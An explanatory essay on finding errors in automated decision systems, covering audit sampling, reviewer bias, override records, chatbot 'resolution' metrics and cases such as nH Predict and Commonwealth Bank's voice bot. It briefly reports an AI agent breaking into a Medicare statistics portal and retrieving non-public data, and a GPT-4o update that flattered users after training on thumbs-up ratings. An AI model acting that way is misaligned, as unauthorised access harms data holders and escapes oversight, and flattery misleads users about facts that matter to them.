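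The model's instructions matter as much as its accuracy. If the insurer asks it to find angry customers, it will miss the polite ones. If the insurer asks only for a count of objections, managers will get a number with no mention of storms. Asking for the fact each customer disputes, in the customer's own words, is more useful because an analyst can then see that 14 people have written about the date. Customers should also know that software reads their messages, since some will have described an illness or a debt.

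No model can read a message that nobody sent, so even a perfect one would miss the nurse whom the hospital group rejected.

Records also reveal errors only when somebody reviews them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026 and retrieved non-public data, and that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Australian government's systems also failed to detect the breach, and the government's investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

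### How many decisions to check

Every method so far needs a trigger, such as a suspicion, a change in the figures or a message from a customer. In a random audit, the organisation instead selects decisions by chance, whether or not anyone complained about them, and has staff examine each one properly.

The sample can be surprisingly small. If 2% of the lender's decisions are wrong, each one that an auditor draws has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that *n* decisions are all right is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. After 35 decisions it is about a half, and after 149 it falls below 5%. In general, for an error rate *p*, the number of decisions that gives a 95% chance of catching at least one error is:

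n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The lender can review fewer files by sampling only refusals. All 200 wrong decisions in the example are among its 4,200 refusals, so 4.8% of refusals are wrong and a sample of 62 is enough. An audit of refusals would not include wrong approvals, but the lender will learn of those when the borrowers stop paying. If reviewers recognise only half the errors they see, the lender needs to sample about twice as many files.

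| Sample drawn from | Reviewers recognise | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | Every error | 149 |
| The 4,200 refusals | Every error | 62 |
| All 10,000 decisions | Half the errors | 299 |
| The 4,200 refusals | Half the errors | 125 |

At half an hour per file, 62 refusals take 31 hours to review, less than one employee's working week. The size of the organisation makes almost no difference to the sample size needed. A bank with ten million decisions a month and the same error rate would also need a sample of 149, because the chance of drawing an error depends on how common errors are, not on the total number of decisions.

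Estimating how many decisions are wrong takes more work than finding a single error. If auditors examine a random sample of 1,000 refusals and find 48 wrong, the lender can be fairly confident that between about 3.4% and 6.1% of all its refusals are wrong, or roughly 145 to 255 people a month. Appeals reveal much less. The Medicare Advantage insurers' appeal figures left almost any error rate possible, but a random sample of 1,000 refusals that nobody appealed would estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points, if reviewers judged them correctly.

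A sample with no errors is also informative, within limits. If the lender checks 149 decisions and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 2%, which still allows for almost 200 wrong decisions a month. Rarer errors require larger samples. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one decision in 2,000, the lender would have to check 5,990 decisions. The insurer has the same problem with its language model. If the model misses 20 objections among the 19,424 conversations it doesn't flag, staff would have to read about 2,900 of those conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed objection.

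### Drawing the sample by group

An overall sample may include very few people from a small group that the software treats badly. Suppose 210 of the lender's 4,200 refusals concern people who have recently moved to the country, and 70 of those refusals are wrong. Of the other 3,990, 130 are wrong. A sample of 62 refusals would contain about three recent arrivals, and even if the lender had wrongly refused one of them, an auditor could attribute the error to chance.

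If the auditors instead draw 100 refusals from each group, they can expect to find about 33 errors among the recent arrivals and three among everyone else, too large a difference to put down to chance. Combining the two samples without weighting them would give an overall error rate of 18%, which is too high because recent arrivals make up half of the sample but only 5% of the people the lender refused. Weighting each group by its share of refusals gives the correct figure of 4.8% (5% of 33.3% plus 95% of 3.3%).

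The lender should choose the groups least likely to complain, such as people who work during office hours or read the language poorly, because it is more likely to hear about other people's problems anyway. It may not know which applicants belong to these groups, and in some countries the law restricts what it can ask. It can still use information it already has, such as the language applicants select on its website or the time they apply.

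### Deciding again without seeing the answer

An audit's reliability depends on the reviewer judging each file independently. A reviewer who can see that the software refused the decorator, and why, may look for reasons to agree. The lender should therefore remove the score and the decision from the file. It should also mix in some approvals, because a reviewer who knows that every file is a refusal still knows what the software decided. Adding 62 approvals to the 62 refusals doubles the work, but it also lets the lender check its approvals.

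Hiding the software's answer from the reviewer won't help if she applies the same rule to the same form. She will see a low income for December and refuse the decorator again. The lender has to ask her whether the applicant is likely to repay, and let her telephone applicants or request bank statements to find out. Otherwise the audit tests only whether the software can follow its instructions, which it almost certainly can.

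Reviewers disagree with each other, so the lender should give some files to two of them. If two experienced loan officers reach different answers on 10% of applications, a reviewer's disagreement with the software on 10% doesn't show that the software is worse than another officer. The lender should first examine the files on which both officers independently disagree with the software.

Using two reviewers also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose they examine the same 1,000 refusals, one finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second one's 24, or 75%. If she caught 75% of all errors, her 30 would mean there are 40 in total. Together they found 36, so about four remain. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If the file gives no hint of an error, neither will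 find it, and the true total will be higher than 40.

### Asking people who did not complain

An organisation can find some errors only by asking the people affected. The lender could telephone a random sample of refused applicants who never objected, and ask whether the information it used was right and whether they have since borrowed elsewhere. If an applicant has comfortably repaid another lender's loan, that is good evidence that the refusal was wrong, although such evidence exists only for people whom another lender accepted.

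Many people won't answer the phone. If the lender rings 200 people, 80 pick up and eight of those describe a clear mistake, then 10% of those who answered were wrongly refused. Among all 200, the share could be as low as 4%, if everyone who didn't answer was correctly refused, or as high as 64%, if all of them were wrongly refused. Ringing another 200 people once would leave the range just as wide. The lender would do better to try the 120 again in the evening, by text message and in other languages.

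These calls can embarrass people who were refused a loan, or raise false hopes that the lender will now offer one. The caller should explain the purpose at once and accept it if the person doesn't want to talk. The lender should also commit beforehand to correcting any mistake it finds, because it would be hard to defend asking someone about a wrongful refusal and then leaving it in place.

### Approving a few refused cases at random

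The most direct way to learn whether refused applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. Each month the lender could approve 100 people whom the software refused because their income was low in the latest month, but whose income over the year looks adequate. Perhaps 40 will default if the software is right about them, compared with about five if it is wrong, as among the lender's other borrowers, and that difference is large enough to show which is true.

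The lender learns about the group, not about each person in it. Many people with a 40% chance of default would repay, so one repaid loan doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong. If 40 of the 100 do default and the lender loses $1,500 on each, the experiment costs $60,000, less the interest from the other 60. The lender can reduce this cost by making smaller loans and leaving out applicants who are far from the cut-off, but the results won't apply to the applicants it leaves out.

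Borrowers can lose more than the lender does. A person who can't repay may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record, so the lender shouldn't offer loans it has good reason to think people can't afford. Many countries' laws forbid such loans. The objection is weaker for applicants near the cut-off, especially if the lender promises not to pursue the debt or report a default. The lender should tell them about the arrangement before they sign.

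Other organisations face different risks. If the storm insurer pays a few refused claims at random, only the insurer loses money, though it will learn little unless someone also inspects the roofs. The hospital group can invite 50 rejected nurses to an interview, which takes some staff time but doesn't commit it to hiring anyone. A court that released defendants at random could put other people in danger. In each case, the experiment should only turn refusals into approvals, because taking a benefit away from someone who qualifies would harm that person for the sake of the organisation's research.

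### Waiting for alarms or sending patrols

Political scientists have long argued about whether this kind of searching is worth the trouble. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress actively looks for misconduct, while in "fire alarm" oversight it gives outsiders ways to report misconduct and responds when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms are usually more efficient because patrols are costly, and that a Congress that waits for alarms hasn't necessarily abandoned its duty.

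*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a continuing dispute among scholars about delegation to expert officials. Some think these officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating to them amounts to abdication. Others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this.

The case for alarms depends on somebody being able to raise them. An industry association that dislikes an agency's ruling knows about the ruling, has lawyers to read it and loses money if it keeps quiet, whereas the decorator has only an email to go on. In the earlier example, software that wrongly refused 200 people a month led to one report to managers, who were already receiving about 20 unrelated complaints. A patrol that checked a sample of 62 refusals would take 31 hours and have a 95% chance of finding the same fault within the month.

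Alarms are better than audits at catching rare, serious faults. If the lender's software wrongly refuses two people in a month because it confuses them with bankrupts of the same name, an audit of 62 refusals has about a 3% chance of including either of them. One of the two may well write to complain, and one letter is enough to reveal the fault if somebody understands it. An organisation that relied on audits alone and closed its complaints desk would almost always miss these people.

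The lender can also use complaints to choose which files to audit. When a letter about irregular income arrives, the auditors can draw their next files at random from refused applicants whose earnings vary from month to month. If half of those refusals are wrong, a sample of five files has a 97% chance of including at least one wrong refusal.

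## Reviewers, developers and suppliers

The imaginary hospital group that rejected a nurse over her career gap may still employ people who could have caught the mistake. Suppose five recruiters share the software's 900 rejections each month and must approve each one before the email goes out. Each recruiter has six hours to review 180 files, or two minutes per applicant. Her screen shows the CV, a score such as 31 out of 100 and the word "reject", with no explanation. Her manager will ask why if she overrides the recommendation, but nobody will question her for accepting it.

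The developers who maintain the software work for the supplier that sold it to the hospital group, and the supplier also keeps the logs. The developers see data, test results and error messages, but they never talk to a nurse. A recruiter may know that nurses often take time off to care for a parent, while a developer knows how many points the software deducts for a career gap. The hospital group's managers need both facts to recognise the fault.

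### Whether reviewers notice a wrong score

From August 2016, staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most families before deciding whether to send someone to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the database wrongly return zeros for some of the facts behind the score, so some families' scores were too high or too low. The fault gave researchers a rare chance to study how staff respond to wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 referrals from before and after the score was introduced.

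The software flagged the families it rated most at risk, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those that the fault had wrongly flagged. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound. After investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score should have been higher and 15% of the others.

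De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this worked because staff had heard the call, could open the county's own records, which still contained the correct facts, and had learned to make these decisions without a score. Someone hired after the launch might do worse, and the hospital group's recruiters, with only two minutes and a CV, almost certainly would. The study was retrospective, so it could not test which of these conditions mattered.

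Automation bias means following a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People received advice that conflicted with other evidence, either from an algorithm or from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, though they may still have followed bad advice from both.

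In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group. If reviewers behave like this at work, they will override fewer mistakes about groups that people already distrust, and a manager who counts overrides will conclude that the software treats those groups well. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority's algorithm had used nationality to judge childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

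Governments often rely on human reviewers to oversee algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight and concluded that most research finds people cannot do what these policies require. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers shift blame for the harm algorithms cause onto junior staff.

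The Allegheny results are more encouraging, but they don't refute him. Staff still investigated more than half of the families the fault had wrongly flagged, though some may have needed a visit for other reasons. How well reviewers do also depends on where they work. *How Context Matters*, a study of a profiling algorithm in Polish job centres, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology shaped caseworkers' oversight. The same reviewer might do better in an office with more time and better records.

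### Corrections that stay in the room

A reviewer who overrides a wrong score helps one person, as the benefits clerk did when she back-dated a claim. Managers learn of the fault behind the score only if somebody notices that the overrides are connected. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the fault in Allegheny was discovered some time after the launch, but they do not say whether the overrides helped anyone find it.

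A simple count of overrides might not have helped. Suppose the fault had caused one in five of the flags. On the county's figures, staff would have overridden about 32% of the correct flags and 43% of the wrong ones, or 34% overall. A manager looking at 100 flagged cases would have had to notice a rise from 32 overrides to 34, when chance typically moves the number by almost five. A note reading "the score seems to ignore this family's earlier referrals" would have been far more useful.

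Reviewers do comment on these systems, but mostly to each other. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers discuss each report of suspected child abuse and decide whether to investigate. In a randomised trial, the county let some teams see a risk score after they had reached a first view. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, only some of which came with a score, and found only two cases in which the score changed the decision.

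Caseworkers who disagreed with a score usually found reasons to dismiss it. They thought the software gave too much weight to old history or to alcohol, and they knew it could not read the new report. One said that if the score wasn't high for a family in which a child had died, there was a problem with the tool. A developer could check that claim in an afternoon, but it would probably have been forgotten by the next case if a researcher had not been filming.

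Some of the caseworkers' theories were wrong. For example, several caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the model didn't use criminal records. Their three hours of training did not cover the technical details, and some admitted they had not read the materials. Their criticisms would still have been worth collecting, but someone who knew the model would have had to separate the valid ones from the mistaken ones.

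Staff in Allegheny paid more attention to their scores. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that the model would have flagged. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of flagged cases. One likely reason is that Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a flag, while Douglas County's teams had already formed an opinion when they saw the score. Douglas County's arrangement seems better for feedback, because when a team disagrees with the score, there is a record of what it thought before the software could influence it. But the counties differ in other ways, and neither study included an experiment that compared the two arrangements directly.

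Some reviewers know that a score is wrong but can do little about it. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines a US county that uses an algorithm to decide who gets priority for housing. The algorithm scores people from 1 to 10 by predicting events such as frequent emergency-room visits and a jail booking. One county worker described a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses but scored three. Another pointed out that a person who stops going to the emergency room may have moved into a tent and become sicker, but the algorithm would treat the missing visits as a sign of lower risk and give that person lower priority for housing.

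If staff thought a score failed to reflect someone's needs, county policy let them run an older questionnaire or ask for the person to receive priority. But one worker said of the questionnaire, "we're really not supposed to do that". Workers also didn't know how the algorithm reached its scores. One said the developers had told her supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage".

One service provider recalled discussing the old questionnaire with county officials at least once a year, and suggesting new questions, until the algorithm was introduced. A county worker doubted that people could give useful feedback on the algorithm. But when Kuo and colleagues used comic strips to explain it to 21 people, the participants raised specific objections to its data and aims. Only four of the 21 were county workers, and the study recorded participants' opinions of the scores without checking how many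 scores were wrong. Still, it is good evidence that people had informed criticisms of the algorithm and no way to raise them with the county.

### Staff held to the algorithm's prediction

A reviewer may have a personal reason to agree with the software. In the United States, this is a main issue in a dispute over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The tool compares each patient with about six million others in a database. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the country's largest health insurer.

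The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to a caseload of 100 such patients, staff could have granted 17 extra days in total. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

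If these reports are accurate, the target would have corrupted two sources of feedback. Staff would have had to risk their jobs to say that a patient couldn't yet climb her own stairs. The data would also have made the algorithm look more accurate than it was. If an insurer stops paying on day 17 because the software predicted 17 days, many patients will go home on day 17, and an analyst who compares predictions with actual stays will find that they match.

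UnitedHealthcare disputes this account. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025) that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria, and that its staff use the tool to suggest care and help families plan.

Patients and their families sued in November 2023. *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, by the American law firm AGG, quotes their allegation that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. The 90% is the share of appealed refusals that the company or a judge reversed, so the error rate among all refusals remains unknown, as with the Medicare Advantage appeal figures.

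The plaintiffs also claim that UnitedHealth approves any appeal that reaches the late stages so that patients never complete the appeals process (Skilled Nursing News, *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead*, 2025). If this is true, the company would be paying the claims of the most persistent patients while avoiding an outside ruling on how it treats everyone else.

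### What the court has decided so far

No court has ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal law barred most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise.

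The plaintiffs have since won access to internal records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. The company must also produce records from November 2017 onwards of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. These could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it. The order also covers documents on the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, which could show whether anyone senior heard about problems with the tool. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, data and rules.

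The order cites a 2024 US Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but a new contractor, new staff instructions and a new tool were introduced at the same time, and the refusal rate alone can't show how much each contributed to the increase.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that UnitedHealth obtained an extension until 29 April to produce the documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for their request to sue on behalf of all affected customers. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, they opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence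 against their claim for overpaid premiums. A trial is unlikely soon, because under the court's *Scheduling Order* (2025), since partly changed, expert evidence for trial would continue until April 2027.

### What developers see and what managers hear

Developers can readily find a fault that stops the software or leaves a field empty, but they can easily miss one that produces plausible data. In Allegheny, the faulty queries returned zeros, and zero is also the correct entry for a family with no history. A check for missing values will not detect these zeros, but a caseworker who has just read about a family's three earlier referrals will find a zero odd.

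Developers may also describe a fault accurately in terms that mean little to a manager. Suppose the imaginary lender's auditors have found its 200 wrong refusals among 10,000 decisions. The same result can sound reassuring or alarming:

| How a developer might put it | What it describes |
|---|---|
| The model is 98% accurate | 9,800 of 10,000 decisions were right |
| One refusal in 21 is wrong | 200 of 4,200 refusals |
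| We wrongly refuse 2,400 people a year | 200 a month for 12 months |
| One in three refusals of recent immigrants is wrong | 70 of 210 refusals |

Developers usually report accuracy, because they use it to compare models. A manager who hears "98% accurate" has no reason to ask for other figures. She could ask for the number of people wrongly refused, the group with the highest error rate, and two or three real cases described in plain language. If the developers can't supply the cases, probably nobody on the team has looked at one.

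Managers can also misjudge a system if they don't account for its reviewers. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the people who choose an algorithm from those who apply it to individuals, and note that their goals may differ. They show mathematically that even if reviewers can change only a small share of decisions, a manager who ignores those changes may choose the wrong algorithm. If the hospital group's recruiters quietly reinstate every rejected applicant with a career gap, the group's hiring figures will look fine, and its managers may then decide that recruiters no longer need to check the software.

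### What a supplier knows

A supplier can see patterns across its customers that no single customer can see. Suppose 12 hospital groups use the same recruitment software, and recruiters in each group override two rejections a month that were based on a career gap. Each group could easily dismiss its two overrides, but the supplier, which stores everyone's logs, could see 24 a month. Organisations do share tools in practice. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth served Humana, one of UnitedHealth's main competitors, which now faces a similar lawsuit.

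The supplier has little commercial reason to look for faults. If it announces one, customers may want refunds, rejected applicants may sue and a competitor may quote the announcement in its sales pitch. It can avoid these risks by telling each hospital group that the software is working as designed. That may be true, because the software was designed to mark down career gaps.

The hospital group has the most power over the supplier before it signs the contract. It should insist on being able to download the inputs, score and model version for every decision without asking permission each time. The supplier should keep old versions of the model and rerun past applications on request. If the supplier confirms a fault that changed decisions, it should tell every customer within a fixed time, perhaps five working days, and list the decisions affected. The contract should also leave customers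 free to discuss faults with each other and with regulators.

A supplier that pays a penalty for every fault it reports will report fewer faults, so the contract should set a much larger penalty for faults the supplier knew about and concealed. A small charity may be unable to negotiate such terms with a large software company, but it could buy jointly with other charities or choose a simpler system whose records it can keep itself.

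### Making an override worth reading

The hospital group could start by asking recruiters to give a reason for each override and name the fact that the software got wrong or ignored. An analyst can then search for "career gap" and find every case in which a recruiter mentioned it. But requiring a reason makes disagreeing slower than agreeing, which gives a recruiter with two minutes per file an incentive to agree. The group can reduce this problem by also asking for a reason on one in 20 approvals, chosen at random, and by not counting the time spent giving reasons against the recruiter.

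Managers should look into both very low and very high override rates. If a typical recruiter overrides nine of her 180 rejections in a month, and the group assigns files at random, a recruiter would override none by chance in only about one month in 10,000. A recruiter with no overrides may be clicking "approve" without reading, or she may be afraid of her manager. If a recruiter overrides 40, her manager should read her reasons before correcting her, as with the benefits clerk who rejected unusually many claims.

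When every recruiter has a low override rate, managers learn nothing by comparing them. The managers can then mix in ten old applications that they know the software wrongly rejected, with the names changed. If recruiters catch eight of the ten, their low override rate is reassuring. If they all miss the same five, the screen probably lacks something they need.

Staff who object also need protection. No manager should reward recruiters for agreeing with the software or set a target for how closely they follow it. A recruiter should be able to report a suspected fault to the risk team or internal audit without going through the manager who bought the system. Someone should then tell her what came of the report. Otherwise she will probably stop reporting faults, as the benefits clerk's colleague did after complaining twice about a deadline.

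Developers could spend a day every few months sitting with the recruiters or answering applicants' calls. In Douglas County, a developer in the room could have told caseworkers that the score ignored criminal records, and would have heard their remark about child deaths. After the sessions run by Kuo and colleagues, some service providers approached the county about improving the algorithm, and one woman decided to update her medical records. This offers a little support for this kind of contact, but the study had no comparison group, and contacting the county does not ensure that a fault is fixed.

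None of these studies tested whether override records, staff protection, developer visits or contract terms bring more faults to managers' attention. The Allegheny study is the best evidence that reviewers with their own information can correct some errors, which is a reason to record what they know. The case for the other measures rests mainly on reasoning about what people see and what they risk by reporting it.

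An organisation could test several of them without much difficulty. Douglas County randomly assigned which of its teams saw a score, and the hospital group could randomly assign recruiters to the new override form or the old one. It could then plant the same fault in both groups' files and measure how long each group takes to report it to a manager. Green would require this kind of evidence before a government uses an algorithm. An agency would have to justify the system in writing, show that its plans for human oversight work, and win public approval before using it.

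## What managers and boards are told

Senior managers rarely read complaints or transcripts. They read a monthly report that reduces thousands of decisions and conversations to a few percentages. At the imaginary storm insurer, the manager in charge of the chatbot learns that it handled 20,000 conversations in June and passed 2,000 to staff. The other 90% ended without reaching staff, a share the industry calls the containment rate.

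The bus driver whose roof claim the software refused is in that 90%. He told the chatbot that the insurer should have paid, got no help and gave up for the evening. He counts towards the containment rate in the same way as a customer who asked for a claim number and got it. The insurer could also raise the rate to 100% without improving its service, by removing the button that connects customers to staff.

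### When silence counts as a solved problem

A resolution rate is supposed to count only conversations in which the chatbot solved the problem, which should make it a better measure. But the chatbot can't detect whether the problem went away, so the supplier has to decide what to assume when a customer stops typing.

Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation that its customer service chatbot, Fin, resolves. It calls a resolution "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "that helped", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. According to its help page, Intercom counts an assumed resolution and charges for it even if the customer is frustrated with the answer and just leaves.

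Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects that a customer is frustrated and passes them to a person, or if Fin's last message was a question that the customer never answered. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But Intercom still counts a conversation as resolved if the customer asks for a person and then gives up when Fin first requests some details.

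Fin's marketing page, *AI Resolution Rate*, puts its average resolution rate at 76% across more than 8,000 business customers and claims that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions". Under the help page's rules, however, Fin excludes conversations with dissatisfied users only when it detects the dissatisfaction. The marketing page sensibly advises buyers to ask any supplier whether it counts inactivity as resolution, which Intercom does when the inactivity follows an answer.

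Microsoft has a similar rule in Copilot Studio, its software for building chatbots. According to its *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, a session can count as "resolved implied" when it times out without the user confirming anything. If the chatbot was still waiting for the user's input, the session counts as abandoned instead. The chatbot's last message to the bus driver was a statement that his claim was closed, so under either company's rules his silence would probably count as success. Microsoft's satisfaction score wouldn't correct this unless he filled in the survey at the end.

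Some deployers have noticed the problem. In *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), a post on Intercom's user forum, one reports a wide gap between confirmed and assumed resolutions and says that many of the assumed ones were not resolved. Another post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that Intercom cancels a resolution only if the customer reopens the same conversation, so a customer who telephones the next morning still counts as resolved. These are individual users' observations and do not measure how often this happens. A third user asked for a count of customers who get back in touch after an assumed resolution, and Intercom has marked the request, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), as released.

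The storm insurer can work out how much the chatbot's resolution rate depends on customers who went silent. Suppose that in 5,000 of June's 20,000 conversations the customer confirmed that the chatbot had helped, and in 13,000 the customer stopped replying. The true resolution rate could be anything from 25%, if the chatbot failed everyone who went silent, to 90%, if it helped them all. A supplier charging Intercom's price of $0.99 each would earn $12,870 from the silent conversations, so the insurer shouldn't expect the supplier to look into them unprompted.

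To narrow the range, the insurer can contact a random sample of the silent customers. If 200 of them reply and 60 still have the problem, the chatbot failed about 3,900 of the 13,000, and its resolution rate was about 70%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is between roughly 66% and 75%, although people who don't reply may differ from those who do.

### What an average hides

An accurate percentage can still mislead a manager. The imaginary lender makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. Suppose they all affect the 500 applicants who do seasonal work, such as fruit pickers and ski instructors, whose latest month's income is a poor guide to their annual income. A manager who sees only the overall error rate of 2% would not know that the rate for seasonal workers is 40%.

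| | Applicants | Wrong decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 500 | 200 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 0 | 100% |
| All applicants | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

A manager who sees only the bottom row would not know that the software gets two in five decisions about seasonal workers wrong. The trend can mislead her too. Suppose the lender had made 100 mistakes about seasonal workers and 100 about everyone else, and a software update then changed those numbers to 150 and 20. Overall accuracy would rise from 98% to 98.3%, while accuracy for seasonal workers would fall from 80% to 70%.

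Averages over time can also hide faults. A fault that wrongly refuses a fifth of all applicants for one week adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the year's error rate. A board that reads annual figures might mistake that increase for ordinary variation.

Breaking the results down by group helps, but the lender has to choose the groups and may not think of seasonal workers. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If the lender compares 20 groups and flags any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, it should expect about one false alarm even when the software treats everyone alike. It can check for this by drawing a fresh sample from any flagged group before blaming the software.

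### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Managers sometimes act on a measure that their own staff could have told them to doubt. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, put an AI voice bot on its enquiries line in June 2025, according to the Finance Sector Union. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* reports that the bot asks callers what they need and passes them to the right specialist. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. It claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

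The Finance Sector Union told Information Age that calls were in fact increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. It took the bank into a formal dispute and complained in *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* that the bank had produced no evidence for its figure of 2,000. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. Its spokesperson called the decision an error and said the first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

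The bank admitted to a mistake about staffing but did not concede in its statement that the bot had failed. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* relays a report in the Australian Financial Review that the bank conceded calls had risen but still insisted on its figure of 2,000. Both could be true. Microsoft, which helped to build the bank's new customer service platform, says the bank's contact centres handle 50,000 phone calls a day. A saving of 2,000 calls a week would be less than 1% of the 250,000 calls in a five-day week, and a small rise in demand could easily outweigh it. The two figures may not cover the same phone lines, but a saving of that size was a weak basis for deciding how many people the bank needed.

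The Centre for Future Work's *An industry at risk*, which takes the workers' side, gives a more damaging explanation, that the bot sent callers to the wrong place and they had to ring back repeatedly. If so, the count of calls the bot handled would have gone up each time it failed someone. The bank has not confirmed this explanation. The union's account of overtime is the best evidence that staff knew something was wrong before the decision-makers accepted it.

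The bank has since automated much more. Microsoft reports that in May 2026 about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions were "resolved end-to-end", on a platform that handles more than two million voice and message conversations a month. Microsoft doesn't define "resolved" there. The platform uses Copilot Studio, whose standard categories can count a conversation as resolved when the customer doesn't reply, but the bank may have used a stricter definition. *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*, published by Information Age in July 2026, gives a rounder figure, reporting that the chatbot resolves "almost nine in every 10" customer conversations.

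Information Age also cites a Bloomberg report that hundreds of outsourced workers who answered the bank's online chats had lost their jobs as AI took over more conversations. If some of the 84.6% were people who gave up and later tried again, these workers were among the most likely to have heard from them.

### Good test results at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that make language models can test them far more thoroughly than a lender or an insurer can. Two of these companies have published accounts of faults their tests missed.

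*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that it released and then withdrew. Before the release, the company ran its usual tests and an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users try the new version while others keep the old one. Both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as the wrong decision.

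OpenAI had also made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the update, which it thought had weakened an existing check on flattery. People often like an answer because it agrees with them. Someone told he is right to stop taking his medication may well click the thumbs-up, which will improve the company's satisfaction figures. OpenAI promised to let such concerns block future releases even when the tests look good. The imaginary lender could apply the same principle when a loan officer finds the refusals odd but can't yet explain why.

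*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults at Anthropic that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Users noticed first, but Anthropic initially found their complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not pick up the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

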